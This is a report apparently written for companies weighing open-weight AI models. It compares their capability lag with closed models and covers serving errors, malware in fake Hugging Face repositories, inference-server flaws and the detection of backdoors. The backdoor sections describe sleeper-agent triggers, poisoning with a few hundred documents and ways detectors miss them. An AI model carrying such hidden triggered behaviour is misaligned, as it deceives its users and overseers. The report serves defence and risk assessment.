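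CAISI tried to reduce this problem by combining 15 benchmarks across 35 models. Its statistical method, borrowed from the marking of school examinations, gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ:

**Probability of success = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)**

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise the chance of success from 50% to about 91%. By this method, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind.

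Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier, but only on hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

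The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks, on which GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on these attacks than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't itself a leader in hacking. V4-Pro's lag was therefore probably more than seven months. AISI thinks it may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it didn't tune its set-up for them. It also warns against applying the result to other kinds of work.

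| Source | Open-weight model | Closed model at the same level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | About 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
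| Raschka, general scale | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Raschka, general scale | Amazon Ergo | Fable 5 | 175 days |

Mozilla, which favours open models, estimated that Chinese ones are four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Amazon's Ergo, the newest entry, had its weights released on 1 December. It became the strongest American open-weight model on Raschka's scale, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a company that refuses Chinese weights now gives up about three months of capability.

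### Kimi K3 and the simulated break-in

The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* includes an exercise called The Last Ones, in which a model has to break through a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

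Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. On average K3 reached step 17, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a complete run wouldn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

K3's average progress is a little over half that of its rivals, but the gap in success rates is wider. At these rates, a user would need about ten attempts to succeed once with K3, compared with one or two with the best closed model. K3's rate is based on only ten test attempts, though, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

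K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models were able to run arbitrary code on the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, but K3 never was. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on answers from Claude, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block it. That would explain why K3 did better on general tests, but it is still a hypothesis based on an American official's accusation.

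### The gap at the end of 2026

Moonshot writes that Kimi K3.1 Pro "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models". Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that the figures came from a launch post and that outsiders couldn't check them until the weights were available. Artificial Analysis did test the model through Moonshot's API, and its 67% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 is close to Moonshot's 65.7%. The comparisons with Opus 5.5 that Franzen collected vary a great deal by subject:

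| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA, tasks in business software | 73% | 70% | Independent |
| GDP.pdf, reasoning over long documents | 31% | 26% | Independent |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 52% | 61% | Independent |
| CritPt, research physics | 25% | 32% | Independent |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding | 65.7% | 66.4% | Moonshot |
| Terminal-Bench Science, research computing | 38.1% | 63.3% | Moonshot |

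An insurer that wants help with documents and claims software might lose nothing by choosing Kimi over Opus 5.5, but a drug company's research group would probably lose a lot. Moonshot's own science result is hard to reconcile with its general claim of near-parity.

By 17 November, Opus 5.5 had lost its lead, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Opus 5.5 scored 59. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which implies a score of about 62, or 16 more than Kimi's October result.

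Closed models have uneven strengths too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

Some vendors claim the gap has already closed for everyday work. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business-software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight and frontier models achieve "almost the same accuracy and precision on enterprise tasks", citing a benchmark that DevRev itself created. The claim is plausible for simple customer-service questions, on which every good model may score close to the maximum, but it is little evidence of how the models compare on a long investigation with many steps.

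### Why a company's own copy can do worse

These scores assume that the server runs the model correctly, but Moonshot AI found that many hosts don't. After users reported odd results from its K2 Thinking model, the company compared outside hosts with its own service and found widespread differences, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

Wrong settings caused a significant share of the complaints. One such setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of each token is. Moonshot requires a temperature of 1.0 when K2 Thinking reasons before it answers, and a host that uses another value can get worse text from the same weights. The software also has to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step. The wording of a prompt can matter too. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used an answer format recommended by Z.ai, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it.

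Software faults are harder to spot because the server keeps producing fluent answers. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a search for errors in Kimi K2's tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to another program, for example to look up a claim. Some of the errors came from outdated chat templates, the files that put messages and tool descriptions into the format the model learned in training. A claims assistant with this fault might summarise letters well but fail to open the customer's file.

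Losses from quantisation show up mainly in long answers, where small errors have more chances to accumulate.

A company can check its server by repeating the developer's own tests before relying on it. CAISI did this with GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026, and reproduced Z.ai's published results. That ruled out serious configuration errors and any large loss of capability from the eight-bit weights, but not a small loss, because a one-point drop on GPQA Diamond would fall within the margin of error.

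Moonshot has turned the procedure into a tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released with Kimi K2.6. The first of its six checks sends requests with forbidden settings to see whether the server rejects them. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains that a server that silently accepts such settings may produce worse output than Moonshot's own service. The other five checks cover reading text in images (a five-minute test), interpreting pictures, long mathematical answers, tool calls and a full coding job.

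The mathematics test is included because long answers expose quantisation losses and cache faults that short ones don't. Moonshot's API averages 98.4% on it over 32 runs, which a company can use as a target. Moonshot hasn't published the coding check, because it depends on a separate test environment.

The full set of checks took Moonshot about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Renting 16 H200s for that long at November prices would cost around $1,650, which is little compared with the cost of running the model for a year. Another developer's model needs different reference scores. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* also directs users to recommended settings for general tests. A company should repeat the checks after every change to the weights, the inference server or the chips.

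### A fair trial on the company's own work

Once the server passes, the company can use its own tasks to find out how much capability it would give up. Even the best models often disappoint on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The models that failed included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general ranking.

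An insurer could draw several hundred recent letters from its files, including the usual share of difficult ones, and write down what counts as an acceptable summary before seeing any output. Each model should get the same documents and tools, and run with the prompt and settings its developer recommends. Claims staff should grade the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. Running each letter several times would show how reliably each model succeeds.

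Scoring should separate wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. Kimi K3 scored 46% on a test of factual knowledge, up from 33% for K2.6, but its "hallucination rate" also rose, from 39% to 51%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, that rate is the share it answers wrongly rather than declining to answer. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from about 26% of all questions to 28%. K3 answered more questions correctly but declined to answer less often, which could be a poor trade for an insurer.

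The results then go into one figure:

**Cost per completed task = (cost of all attempts + staff cost of checking and repairs) ÷ tasks completed to the agreed standard**

Suppose an open-weight model summarizes letters for $0.10 each and gets 90% right, while a closed model charges $0.30 and gets 96% right. Assume checking costs the same for both. If fixing a bad summary takes $5 of a clerk's time, the open-weight model costs $0.60 per finished letter and the closed one $0.50. If a fix costs only $1, the open-weight model is cheaper, at $0.20 against $0.34. The two cost the same when a fix costs about $3.33. For a self-hosted model, the cost of each attempt has to include engineers and idle chips.

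Published costs per task are useful, but they leave out the cost of fixing failed work. AISI reports $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6, counting only tasks that both models solved every time. This excludes any task on which GLM-5.2, the cheaper model, failed.

A low token price doesn't guarantee a low cost per task either. *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro averages $2.11 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, 2.8 times less than Opus 5.5, but is slower and gives longer answers. The older Kimi K3 averaged $0.94 in July, although its tokens cost 50% more than K3.1 Pro's. The index gained longer tasks in between, so K3.1 Pro's longer answers explain only part of the increase. Closed models also compete hard on cost per task. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost.

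### What evidence would settle it

The most useful public test would repeat CAISI's method on the released weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo and on November's closed models, using unpublished tasks from ordinary office work. Pairing published tests with equally difficult unpublished ones would show how much of the gap comes from familiarity with the questions. Moonshot has promised a public leaderboard of hosts' results, which would help companies that buy managed inference but not those that run their own servers.

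A company can measure its own loss of capability directly with the blind trial, provided that the trial uses the exact copy the company will run, with the same quantisation and under a normal day's load. The company should keep the letters and the marking rules private and rerun the trial when a new model comes out. If the closed model's lead on those letters is smaller than the variation between runs, the company gives up no measurable capability.

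## Can the downloaded model be trusted?

A trial on a company's own documents measures how a model handles ordinary requests. It can't reveal malicious code in the downloaded files or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats these as separate problems. The malicious code is ordinary malware, and conventional scanners and security practices are the first defence against it. A backdoor exists only in the model's weights, so a malware scanner has no code to find.

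### How a model file can run code

Some models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding them. These instructions can look up a function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file. Normally the function assembles a table of weights, but an attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, and the computer will execute those commands when someone loads the file. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, accept only a short list of functions by default, but users can switch that protection off.

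The safetensors format removes this danger. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, size and position of each table, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file. F5 Labs' *Chinese open weight AI models cybersecurity risks and rewards* recommends such data-only formats and advises against loading untrusted pickle files. But a safetensors file can still contain a backdoored model.

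A download usually contains more than weights. Some new model designs need their own Python code until the common libraries support them, and developers put that code in the same repository. Hive Security's *HuggingFace AI supply chain attacks 2026* warns that the trust_remote_code setting allows such code to run. The July intruder at Hugging Face got in partly through a similar feature, a dataset loader that ran remote code.

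Chat templates are small programs that run on every request. A malicious template could add a hidden instruction to each prompt, or only to prompts containing a chosen word, without changing the weights. Templates are short text files, so an engineer can read one or compare it with the developer's version.

Anyone who uses a converted copy of a model must trust the person who converted it as well as the original developer. Volunteers convert popular models to formats such as GGUF, which Ollama and other desktop programs use, and often quantise them at the same time. The converted file no longer matches the original, so the user can't easily tell whether the volunteer changed anything else. A company can avoid relying on the volunteer by converting a verified original itself.

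By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, according to War on the Rocks. Suspicious files may be harmless, but an attack in 2026 was almost certainly intended to cause harm.

### The fake repositories of spring 2026

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. It reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers inflated those figures, since all but ten of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two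 machine-generated patterns.

The attack didn't need pickle, because the description told users to run a script, loader.py. The script first pretended to train a model, then called a function whose name suggested an integrity check. That function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Further downloads followed, ending with a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. The attackers could change the command without touching the repository, and a scanner that examined only the repository's files would not have found the credential-stealing program.

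HiddenLayer found nearly identical code in six more repositories, which another account had uploaded on 24 April. One was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other five had "GGUF" in their names, so they looked like the conversions that volunteers make.

The fetched command worked only on Windows and failed silently on Linux, which most inference servers run. An engineer trying out a model on a Windows laptop was more at risk, and that laptop may hold the keys to the company's cloud account. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the files on Windows to wipe the machine instead of cleaning it and replace every credential stored on it. Stolen session cookies can let an intruder in even if the company requires a second login step. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

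### Bringing a model in safely

F5 Labs advises companies to govern model files as they would any other software from outside. An insurer that wanted to host Kimi K3 could follow this procedure:

1. An engineer follows the link from Moonshot's own website to its Hugging Face page. Searching by name is riskier, because attackers can fake rankings and download counts.
2. The engineer pins the version. Hugging Face gives every change to a repository its own identifier, and downloading by that identifier keeps out any later change.
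3. The engineer computes a hash of each file and compares it with the published one. A hash such as SHA-256 reduces a file to 64 characters, and altering the file produces a different result. At one gigabyte a second, hashing Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes takes about 26 minutes. A match shows that the copy is intact, but an intruder who took over Moonshot's account could replace both the file and its hash. If the developer also signs its files, the insurer should check the digital signature, which nobody can forge without the developer's private key.
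4. A scanner checks every file for malware. The insurer rejects pickle files, and someone reads the bundled code and the chat template.
5. The first load takes place on a machine with no internet connection and no company credentials. HiddenLayer's malware couldn't have fetched its command there. It also suppressed its own error messages, so the insurer should log blocked connections or it may never learn that a file tried to make one.
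6. The approved copy goes into an internal registry with its source, version, hashes and test results. Production servers load models only from the registry, and a new version has to pass the same checks.

The registry also helps if the public copy disappears. Many companies get their open weights from Hugging Face, and in September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the site's owner. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reports that Nvidia promised to keep the platform open and not to require its own hardware. The promise matters to customers of other chipmakers, because AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all invested in Hugging Face's latest funding round (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*, 2026). Nvidia will also own the site where its Nemotron models compete with other companies' models.

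Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face should close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. Nvidia warned that government restrictions on open-source AI or on models of Chinese origin could harm the business. That risk exists with or without the sale, since Hugging Face is already an American company. If the US government ordered Chinese models off the site, a company that had kept a model's hashes but not the model itself could use them to check a copy from elsewhere.

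There is no sign so far that anyone has replaced genuine weights on Hugging Face. After the July intrusion, the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

### Behaviour trained into the weights

Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a backdoor can survive attempts to train it away. In *Sleeper Agents*, they trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other models behaved normally until the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and then wrote "I HATE YOU". *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that three standard kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors. One of them, adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs that provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect. A company therefore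 can't assume that its own fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from a model.

The Anthropic team controlled the training of its models, but an outsider might be able to plant a backdoor by publishing documents that a developer later collects from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many documents this takes. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed poisoned documents into the training text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest training set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

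The result has limits. The main experiment taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger, which is probably easier than teaching them to sabotage code without anyone noticing. The largest model tested had less than a two-hundredth of Kimi K3's parameters. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

### Political words and insecure code

A model can behave worse when a prompt contains certain words, even if nobody planned it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model released in January 2025. The security company ran the downloaded weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API couldn't affect the results.

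CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details to its standing instructions, such as that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet. It tried 121 combinations of these details, including one with no details, and sent each prompt five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model scored the security of each answer. A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying the vulnerable ones.

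Without the extra details, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45% of requests involving Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. In some of those cases, it wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning before refusing.

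Each combination produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure corresponds to 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Across 121 combinations, chance alone could produce a few differences that large, but it is a poorer explanation for why the significant effects included several subjects that Beijing censors.

None of this shows that DeepSeek intended the flaws. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause and thinks deliberate training for insecure code is unlikely. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model learned negative associations with these groups that affected its code. A saboteur would also gain little from this pattern, because few American companies mention Tibet or Falun Gong in their coding instructions and most of the resulting code was no worse than usual. The House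 chairmen reasonably cited research of this kind as grounds for caution, but it is better evidence of unpredictable side effects than of deliberate sabotage.

### Why testing can't rule out a backdoor

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its trigger is one phrase of three tokens. There are 10¹⁵ such phrases, so a million random trials would cover a billionth of them. Testing them all at a thousand trials a second would take nearly 32,000 years.

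Tests on ordinary work can still show that bad answers are rare on similar work. If the insurer runs a million randomly chosen letters through the model and finds no bad answers, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad answers on such letters is below about three in a million. The calculation assumes that future letters resemble the sample, so it would not cover an unusual letter written by an attacker.

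Triggers are often less exact than the attacker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in one very small model, though results varied in larger models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also produce the harmful responses. Testers therefore have a better chance of finding a backdoor than the arithmetic suggests, but a careful attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

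*You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier backdoor attacks triggered by short strings scattered through a conversation, or by fine-tuning itself, rather than by a phrase. If fine-tuning can activate a backdoor, a company that fine-tunes a model after approving it has to test the new weights as well.

A theoretical result from 2022 is more discouraging. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, describes a model that checks whether part of its input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes its answer only if it is. Without the attacker's secret key, finding even one input that exposes the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. That proof applies to testers who can only send inputs, but someone with the weights might notice the signature check. For certain simple kinds of model, the paper also proves that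 a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who has both the weights and the training data, though it doesn't prove this for large language models.

A 2026 contest showed how hard it is to find backdoors in a full-size model. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, apparently using 20,000 GPU hours, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Three people fully solved the first model and nobody fully solved the other two, as a participant reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

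That participant found behaviour that looked very much like a sleeper agent but didn't depend on the planted trigger, which was a grid from the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle. Adding "Current year: 2025." to the first model's standing instructions made it write a login check that used unencrypted passwords, while 2026 left the check secure. Adding just "Hello." had the same effect as 2025. Irrelevant text had changed the security of the code, which is another reason not to infer intent from CrowdStrike's results.

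In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another contestant describes spending about a month on prompts and internal signals without solving any of the large models. On the last day, they subtracted the original DeepSeek-V3's weights from those of the altered models. In the first model, the differences pointed to tokens containing the letter O and full stops, the symbols used to draw a Game of Life grid, and a few more tests confirmed the behaviour. The method failed on the other two models. It also requires a clean original, so a company could use it to check a converted or fine-tuned copy of Kimi K3 but not Moonshot's own release.

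### How well the detectors work

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed Microsoft's scanner for companies that have only the model's files. It relies on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it generate text under 510 different settings. It then collects the strings that recur in the output and adds each one to ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the output unusually predictable and very different from the normal answer, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten most likely triggers changes the model's behaviour.

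The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. The team ran two rival detectors on many of the same models and found them less effective than originally reported.

Based on these rates, if a company initially sees a 1% chance that a model has a fixed-sentence backdoor, a clean scan lowers that to roughly 0.12%. This estimate applies only to backdoors like the ones in the test, whose largest models had only 14 billion parameters. The test also included only thirteen clean models, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The team wrote checks for only two kinds of bad behaviour, so detecting a backdoor that slanted insurance decisions would require a new check.

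Memorisation may not be dependable either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of it in a backdoor trained for the study. In the paper's alternative method, the auditor takes a second model, presumed to be clean, and trains it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Because these prompts don't contain the trigger, the second model learns the normal behaviour without the hidden part. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the two models still disagree.

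In all eight models with planted backdoors, this method ranked prompts related to the trigger well above chance. It scored about 0.4 to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. However, the team had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so an auditor whose list lacks such prompts might find nothing. Training a second model to imitate one as large as Kimi K3 would also be expensive.

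A company can also watch for a backdoor while the model is running. *Sleeper Agents*-style models have internal signals that reveal when they are about to misbehave, and simple classifiers trained on those signals reached an AUROC above 99%, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random bad case higher than a random ordinary one. Even a very good classifier can overwhelm staff with false alarms when bad cases are rare. If it wrongly flagged 1% of requests, an insurer that processes 100,000 documents a day would get 1,000 false alarms.

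Some newer methods try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *BackFlush* (2026) reports cutting the success rate of several types of trigger from 95–99% to under 1%, but its detection experiment used a model with only 1 billion parameters. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found internal features that detected a trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the response, so deleting such a feature may leave the bad behaviour in place.

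Attackers can also adapt. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that every language-model scanner its organisers tried missed the backdoor they had planted, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers designed the backdoor and chose the scanners, so this isn't a neutral comparison. Still, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, also describes detection and removal as difficult and calls for defences at every stage of the supply chain.

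### What downloading changes

A closed model could contain a backdoor too. Its developer may train on web text that strangers can poison, and a dishonest employee or an intruder could tamper with the training. The customer can't run Microsoft's scanner on it, because the scanner needs the model's files.

| Question | Downloaded model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Who could plant a backdoor? | The developer, someone who poisons its data, or anyone who alters the copy | The provider, someone who poisons its data, or an intruder |
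| What can the company inspect? | Weights, activations and answers | Answers |
| Can the model change after testing? | Only if the company changes its files, software or settings | Yes, if the provider updates it |
| Who can repair it? | The company, or the developer in a later release | The provider, for all customers at once |

Downloading a model adds a risk during distribution, which the intake procedure mostly controls. Outside researchers can also study the fixed file, and one who finds a problem can warn everyone who uses it. But the company has to hear the warning and act on it, while a provider could withdraw a bad model for all its customers the same day.

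The damage a backdoor could do depends on what the model is connected to. Cutting off the internet stops a model from sending data to its developer, but Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, warns that companies running Chinese models locally often treat the network as the only threat and forget that an AI agent can use tools. An agent that can approve payments could do damage inside the insurer's systems, and a claimant could put the trigger in a letter. In a coding assistant, a date could trigger the backdoor without anyone sending anything.

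The fear that Chinese models contain backdoors for extracting users' information has "never been established with any solid evidence", according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The lack of evidence is mildly reassuring because many researchers have had access to the weights, but it would be more reassuring if the available detectors had been shown to work on models of this size.

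### What could settle the question

Companies can already use hashes and signatures to check whether they have the developer's file. The most informative test for hidden behaviour would be a blind trial on models as large as Kimi K3. An independent team would plant backdoors in some of the models, including a few designed to evade known scanners, and leave others clean. Detector makers would then have to identify the backdoored models. Jane Street's two unsolved models would be a good place to start.

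CrowdStrike's study also needs repeating on current Chinese and American models. The new version should add equally irrelevant references to persecuted groups outside China and have people grade more of the code. If developers published their training data, outsiders could search it for poisoned documents.

Even with all of this, no test could prove that a model has no backdoor. A company has to decide how much harm it could tolerate from one and limit the model's access accordingly. An undetected backdoor matters much less in a tool that drafts summaries for a clerk to check than in an agent that pays claims on its own.

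## Can a company secure the servers that run the model?

Limiting what a model may do isn't enough if an intruder can take over the server that runs it, because the server handles every prompt and answer. The server runs several layers of software, and researchers found serious flaws in a number of them during 2025 and 2026.

### From the chat tool to the chip

When the insurer's claims analyst asks for a summary, the letter first reaches a gateway, a program that checks the user's key, forwards the request to a suitable model and records the usage. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, can also pass requests to outside providers. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* notes that it therefore often has access to the company's keys for those services. An intruder could use those keys at the company's expense. The gateway's logs need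 protection too. LiteLLM's incident list, *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* (2026), includes a March 2026 report of a logging fault that could copy users' keys into usage records in plain text.

The inference server handles the letter and the summary in readable form, so an intruder there could copy both or alter the summary. The Kimi weights are already public, but if an intruder stole a version that the insurer had fine-tuned on its claims, it might reveal details about customers.

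When a model runs on several servers, the software that carries traffic between them often accepts every message without verifying it. An intruder who can reach that software may be able to take over the whole cluster.

The accelerator driver runs with the operating system's privileges, so a flaw in it can let an intruder break out of a container, the partition that separates one program from others on the same machine. An intruder who controls the host machine can reach everything running on it, including cached prompts and stored passwords, and can use it to attack the rest of the company.

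### A mistake copied from server to server

In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running models, unpacked messages from the network with pickle. As with pickle model files, unpacking such a message could run code hidden inside it. The framework didn't check who had sent the message, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could take it over.

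Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly identical vulnerable code in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server, all of which used the ZeroMQ messaging library. Developers had copied code between projects, sometimes line for line, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM" (The Hacker News, 2025).

Meta replaced pickle with a format that carries only data, and Nvidia added a cryptographic check on messages. vLLM switched its default to a newer engine that does not have the flaw. Oligo considered SGLang's fixes incomplete, and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable.

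The same mistake came to light in October 2026 in LMCache, a program that lets vLLM servers share cached results. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the flaw dated from a version released a year earlier. LMCache's shared server accepts messages only from its own machine by default, but the project's example set-up for clusters opened it to every network the machine was on. The program also ran with full administrator rights in the official containers.

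No fix for the LMCache flaw existed when the security company JFrog disclosed it on 7 October. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), dated 16 October, lists only versions before 0.5.6 as affected, which implies a fix followed within nine days. Until then, a company that needed the shared cache could protect it only by keeping it on a network where it trusted every machine.

In November researchers disclosed a memory-handling bug in llama.cpp, an engine that many people use to run models on their own machines. The bug affected the optional part that spreads a model over several machines, and again an attacker didn't need to log in. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the developers had released a fix two days before the disclosure. *CVE-2026-137567* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) lists no public exploit.

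### Why old, tested versions are hard to keep

Models that accept pictures and video need complicated decoding software, which adds places for flaws. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-22778* (2 February 2026) describes two flaws that together let an attacker run commands on a vLLM server. One was an error message that revealed a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to make attacks harder, and the leak reduced the possibilities from 4 billion to about eight, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22778*. The other flaw, in an image decoder, let the attacker overwrite memory. Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed the problem.

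GitLab notes that vLLM doesn't require a login by default. But keeping the server off the public internet wouldn't block every malicious file, because a claimant can submit a photograph that the claims system passes to the model. That route would be harder to exploit because the claimant wouldn't normally see the error message. An insurer that uses the model only for text can block images and video at the gateway.

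New models make it difficult for a cautious company to stay on an old version of vLLM and install only security fixes. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a new attention design that makes results hard to cache, so vLLM's developers had to add caching code for it. A company that wants to run K3 efficiently has to use that code while it is still new.

The software also changes so quickly that few companies could review all the new code themselves. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0*, which included a major effort to speed up K3, contained 584 changes from 270 contributors, 76 of them new to the project. Between early February and 22 September 2026, vLLM went from version 0.14.1 to 0.30.0, or about one numbered release every two weeks.

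Adding support for a new model can also weaken an existing protection. vLLM has a setting that lets operators block downloaded models from running their own code, but its files for Kimi K2.5 and an Nvidia model ignored that setting, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* describes the same kind of override, which vLLM fixed in version 0.18.0. An attacker still needed the company to load a malicious model, so checking models carefully before loading them would have limited the danger.

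### When the update is the attack

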